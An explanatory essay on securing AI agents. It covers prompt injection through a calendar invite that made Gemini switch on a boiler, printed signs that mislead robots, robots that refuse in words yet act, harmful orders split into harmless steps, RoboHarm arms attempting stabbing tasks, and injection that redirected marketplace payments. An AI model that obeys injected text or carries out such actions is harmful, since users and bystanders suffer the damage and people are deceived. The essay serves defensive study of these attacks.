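Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a 50% chance of approval with no information, 70% with income alone, 55% with debts alone, and 80% with both. Income adds 20 points when it is included first and 25 when it is included second, so its average contribution is 22.5 points. The average for debts is 7.5 points, and together the two account for the full rise of 30 points.

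These methods don't change the model, so they don't lower its accuracy, but they require extra computation and their explanations may be wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a conflict between a model's complexity and how easily people can interpret it. This conflict arises when a developer replaces a complex model with a simple one, such as a short decision tree. Even then, accuracy may not fall. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that simple models often do just as well on structured data with meaningful variables, such as credit records. Large language models have no such simple replacement.

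### Explaining a long run of actions

Shapley's formula suits a single prediction with a few inputs. An agent that takes 20 steps has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sets of steps, and an exact calculation would require running the agent once for each. At 150 Wh a run, that would take about 157 megawatt-hours, roughly the monthly electricity use of 1,200 Danes. Sampling a small share of the sets would use less energy, but it would not solve the more basic problem that steps depend on each other. If the agent never opens a file, it cannot edit that file in the next step. It would have done something else instead, so it is unclear what value the formula should use for the missing part.

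Researchers have therefore turned to the narrower problem of finding which agent and which step caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the decisive mistake in each log. They then asked language models to find that mistake by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving the section to search. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right 14.2% of the time.

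*AgenTracer* (2025) applies counterfactuals to whole runs. Its developers replaced individual steps in failed runs to see whether the task would then succeed, and planted errors in successful runs so that they knew where the fault lay. They used these examples to train a model with 8 billion parameters, which beat much larger general-purpose models by up to 18% on the logs that Zhang and colleagues had collected. Replaying a run gives better evidence than reading its log because it tests whether a different step would have changed the outcome. However, it requires a task that the developers can safely repeat, which rules out many actions in the physical world.

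A model's visible reasoning does not replace such methods, because it is becoming a less complete record of how the model works, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and give users enough information to interpret the output, among other things. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

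## How could agents that act in the physical world and trade with each other be secured?

The survey treats physical security and trade as separate research directions, but both depend on who an agent is, what it may do and whom it acts for. An assistant that switches on a boiler and one that buys shoes both act on authority a person has given them, and the boiler and the shop need some way to check it.

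### From a calendar invitation to a boiler

Wang and colleagues warn that a weakness in one part of a cyber-physical-social system can cascade into the others. They give no example, but Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes one. Three security researchers put instructions in a calendar invitation sent to a resident of a Tel Aviv flat. When someone asked Google's Gemini assistant to summarise the week's events, it read the instructions along with the appointments. It later followed them, turning off the flat's lights, raising the shutters and switching on the boiler.

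The assistant connected systems that had been separate, so a stranger could reach a heating system by sending a message, without a stolen password. Calendars are designed to accept invitations from other people, the assistant read the calendar because a user asked it to, and the boiler could be controlled because someone had connected it to the assistant.

This was a controlled demonstration, and Google said no malicious hacker had used the flaws. The company also objected that the researchers had changed a default setting for calendar invitations. The researchers replied that some of their 14 attacks worked through an email subject or a document title instead. Google responded by improving its detection of suspicious prompts and asking users for confirmation more often.

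A robot can also pick up instructions from its surroundings. *CHAI* (2025) describes printed signs that misled models in charge of drone landing, driving and aerial tracking, with success rates of up to 93%. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that such an attack can succeed even when the camera works perfectly. The robot reads the sign correctly but wrongly treats it as an order, so a better camera wouldn't help. The robot has to check where the text came from and whether its author is allowed to give orders.

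Ignoring all text would be dangerous too. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a user told a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o to put a toy rabbit in a box. The arm ignored a handwritten warning that the paint was wet. When a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around", the same model refused a legitimate request. The researchers' system, which judges whether text is relevant to the task, handled both cases correctly, though two staged scenes are only weak evidence that it would work elsewhere. Requiring a digital signature on every instruction wouldn't always work either, because a self-driving car has to obey a worker who directs traffic with a hand-held sign, and the worker can't sign it digitally.

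### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Wang and colleagues report a finding from BadRobot, a study of attacks on robots that run on language models, that an agent may reject a harmful action in words and still carry it out. They suggest this happens because developers have many examples of safe text for training but few of safe movement. When this happens, a safety monitor that reads only the robot's words would record a refusal and miss the harmful action. They also note that an agent may decline a harmful order but follow it when someone breaks it into harmless-looking steps.

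Later attacks work without a spoken request. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses cues in a robot's surroundings to provoke dangerous behaviour and succeeds 2.5 times as often as BadRobot.

Newer models often fail in a simpler way, by not refusing at all. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which three models controlled real robot arms. Each model received five hazardous instructions, such as to stab a baby doll or put a power bank in water, and received each one 20 times.

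| Model | Trials | Safety refusals | Hazardous tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 2 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 20 | 34 |
| MolmoAct2 | 100 | None possible in language | 6 |

The 97% in the title of Downing's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (2026) applies only to GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted the harmful tasks 80% of the time. All 20 of its refusals came in the doll scene, where the instruction mentioned stabbing. In several other scenes, it had to infer the danger from the objects on the table, and it never refused those on safety grounds. MolmoAct2, which turns images and instructions directly into movement, had a low completion rate mostly because it was clumsy.

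RoboHarm used only five scenes with one wording each, and its records do not show whether every appliance had power or what every container held. The results are therefore better evidence of what the models would attempt than of how much damage they would do.

The same movement can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another, so a list of forbidden requests would not solve this problem. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto a hand. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* therefore calls for safety layers that work even when the model is wrong, such as protected zones around people. Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök (2026), in *Agentic IoT*, propose a module that checks every command with a physical effect against operating limits before a machine carries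 it out. These limits only cover dangers that an engineer anticipated. A speed limit, for example, would not stop an arm from slowly lowering a power bank into water.

### What zero trust checks

The survey's main proposal for these systems is zero trust, a security design that trusts no party by default and checks every request, wherever it comes from. Suppose a home assistant asks a boiler to heat water to 60°C at six in the evening. A zero-trust controller would handle the request in four steps:

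1. **Identity.** The assistant presents a cryptographic credential, and the controller confirms that it is valid and that nobody has revoked it.
2. **Permission.** The controller checks that the resident has allowed this assistant to heat water, and to this temperature.
3. **Context.** It compares the request with the time, the state of the boiler and the household's usual habits, and asks the resident if something looks odd.
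4. **Log.** It records the request, the decision and the reasons, so that an investigator can reconstruct them later.

Zero trust can verify that a request comes from an authorised agent, but not that the agent is doing what its user wants. The assistant in Tel Aviv would have passed the first two checks, because it was the real Gemini and had permission to use the devices. The third might have flagged a boiler turning on at a strange hour, but not an attack timed to look normal.

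To close this gap, the controller would need to know where the instruction came from so that it could reject any request that began with text from a stranger. But there is often no reliable record of which sentence led to which action. A simpler rule would let outside text make an agent more cautious but never give it a new task. This would have protected the boiler and let the robot arm heed the wet-paint warning. A misleading sign could still make a robot stop, though, and stopping can be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

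Current standards are better at identity and permission. *Internet of Agents* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, May 2025), a survey that shares six of its nine authors with the older one, compares several protocols for agents. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, uses OAuth, a standard that gives software limited access to an account without the user's password. Google's Agent2Agent protocol also supports OAuth, and lets each agent publish a card that lists its abilities and the login it requires. The Agent Network Protocol uses decentralised identifiers, which an agent can prove it controls without a central authority. A network of this kind has to spread news of a revoked credential almost instantly, which is hard with millions of agents.

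The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the general zero-trust design in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020). In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposed a project to adapt existing identity standards to agents. The paper covers how a person delegates authority to an agent and how an organisation traces the agent's actions back to that person. The centre asked for comments on the paper, which sets no requirements.

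### Could agents follow the law?

Wang and colleagues also propose building legal reasoning into agents so that they consider the legal consequences of their actions. Their only citation for this is a paper by Liu and colleagues that trains models on simulated social interactions, because ordinary training lacks them. Such training might teach an agent what people approve of, but it doesn't teach the agent how to find the relevant statute or apply it to a case.

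O'Keefe and colleagues argue more fully in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders, even from their users. Otherwise, they warn, agents could become "AI henchmen" that break the law whenever it suits the person in charge. The law could impose duties on agents without giving them rights. One advantage of having agents follow the law is that legislatures and courts have already settled many questions that a developer would otherwise have to decide alone.

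But the law is often vague, varies between countries and depends on facts that an agent can't see, such as whether a person consented. An agent that refuses whenever it is unsure would be of little use, and always obeying the law could mean helping to enforce an unjust one. Lawful actions can also be physically dangerous. For example, a robot could put a screwdriver in its owner's toaster without breaking the law, because the owner may lawfully ruin their own toaster.

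### One purchase on a blockchain

The survey's fourth direction, the "value ecosystem" of trading agents, is built on the blockchain, a shared ledger. Many computers keep copies of the ledger, so no single party can change an entry without the others noticing.

A delivery robot might need a list of today's closed pavements, which another agent sells for five cents. The robot's agent sends the money to a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the payment until set conditions are met. The seller delivers the list as a file. An oracle, a trusted service that feeds outside facts into the blockchain, reports that the file has arrived and that its digital fingerprint matches the one in the offer. The contract then pays the seller. If no file arrives within a minute, it refunds the buyer. The blockchain records the outcome.

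This arrangement protects the buyer from a seller who takes the money and sends nothing. It offers less protection against bad data, because a matching fingerprint shows that the file is the one on offer but not that the pavements are closed. Checking them with a camera or an inspector could easily cost more than five cents. The ledger also doesn't show whether the robot's owner wanted the list, a gap that zero trust also leaves.

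Wang and colleagues name three obstacles. The first is making transfers between blockchains, which cannot normally read each other's records. A common solution is a bridge, which locks money on one chain and issues a matching token on another. Bridges hold large sums, which attracts thieves. In 2022, thieves took more than $600 million from the Ronin bridge.

The second obstacle is a transaction that needs several contracts on different chains. If the robot pays on one chain and receives access to the data on another, both steps must succeed or both must fail, because otherwise one side loses out.

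The third is scale. A million agents each buying something once a minute would make about 16,700 transactions a second, while Ethereum's main chain handled roughly 15 a second for much of its history. *Internet of Agents* lists remedies such as splitting the chain into parts or settling many small payments outside it, but notes that they add complexity. It also warns that a public ledger can expose what agents and their users do. Its objection to high energy use is partly out of date, since Ethereum cut its consumption by more than 99% in 2022.

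### What companies built instead

Most commercial systems avoid these obstacles by using their users' existing accounts and cards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026), OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that browse, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Shops do not have to change anything, but they may be unable to tell the agent from its user.

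Payment protocols limit the agent's authority more precisely. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in September 2025, gives a shop a payment token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount, and the agent never handles the card number. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from the same month, uses signed records called mandates. Users sign the exact basket if they are present, or can sign conditions in advance if they will be away, such as a type of shoe and a maximum price.

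Coinbase's x402, released in May 2025, is closer to the survey's vision. When an agent requests a paid web page or service, the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token tied to a currency such as the dollar), and repeats the request. The payment settles on a blockchain, but the buyer and seller can agree to use the same one and avoid transfers between chains. AP2 can also use x402.

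All three protocols can limit losses more easily than prevent bad purchases. An agent allowed to spend up to £100 on running shoes can still spend it all on a poor pair if a dishonest seller misleads it.

### How agents behave in markets

Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft tested how well agents choose in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). In their simulated market, 100 customer agents searched among 300 businesses, exchanged messages with their agents and paid for what they chose. Customer agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as better quality did. In a real market, this would reward businesses for answering quickly rather than improving what they sell.

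Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat with false credentials, invented reviews or prompt injection. Prompt injection redirected all payments to the dishonest businesses when the buying agent ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. These models are more than a year old, so the results are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how current agents would perform.

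In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month, using real money. It chose stock, set prices and answered customers. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15.

In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop largely stopped losing money. Anthropic added a supervising agent, but it approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery without checking whether this was legal, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trade in onion futures.

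### Incentives and identity

The older survey has little on why agents would trade honestly. *Internet of Agents* adds two ways to set prices. One charges for the computing resources an agent uses, which are easy to measure, but the customer also pays for wasted work. The other pays each agent for its contribution to the result, using the Shapley formula that also divides credit among a model's inputs. This is fairer in principle but often impractical to calculate in a large network.

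The newer survey also covers auctions, contracts that reward performance, reputation scores and penalties. In one penalty scheme, an agent pays a deposit that it loses if caught cheating. Suppose a lie earns an agent $1, which it keeps even if caught, and the network detects one lie in five. Lying is then unprofitable on average only if the deposit exceeds $5. Honest agents also make mistakes, so a deposit large enough to deter liars may keep some honest agents out of the market.

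An agent with a bad reputation score can return under a new name, and the fake agents in a Sybil attack can rate each other highly. Incentives therefore depend on the identity checks described above, especially on making new identities hard to obtain or tying each one to a person or company.

### Who is liable when an agent pays wrongly?

An agent cannot be sued, and *Internet of Agents* leaves open how the law should divide fault among developers, operators and possibly the agents themselves. But under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, an electronic agent can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the contract. A user therefore can't escape a purchase just by showing that software made it.

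US rules on electronic payments protect consumers from unauthorised transfers, but generally not from transfers by someone they gave access to their account. It is unclear how courts will apply this exception to an AI agent that a dishonest seller has misled. A signed AP2 mandate would at least show what the user approved, and card networks let customers dispute a charge. A stablecoin payment has no dispute procedure by default, so a user who pays that way may have to recover the money from the seller directly.
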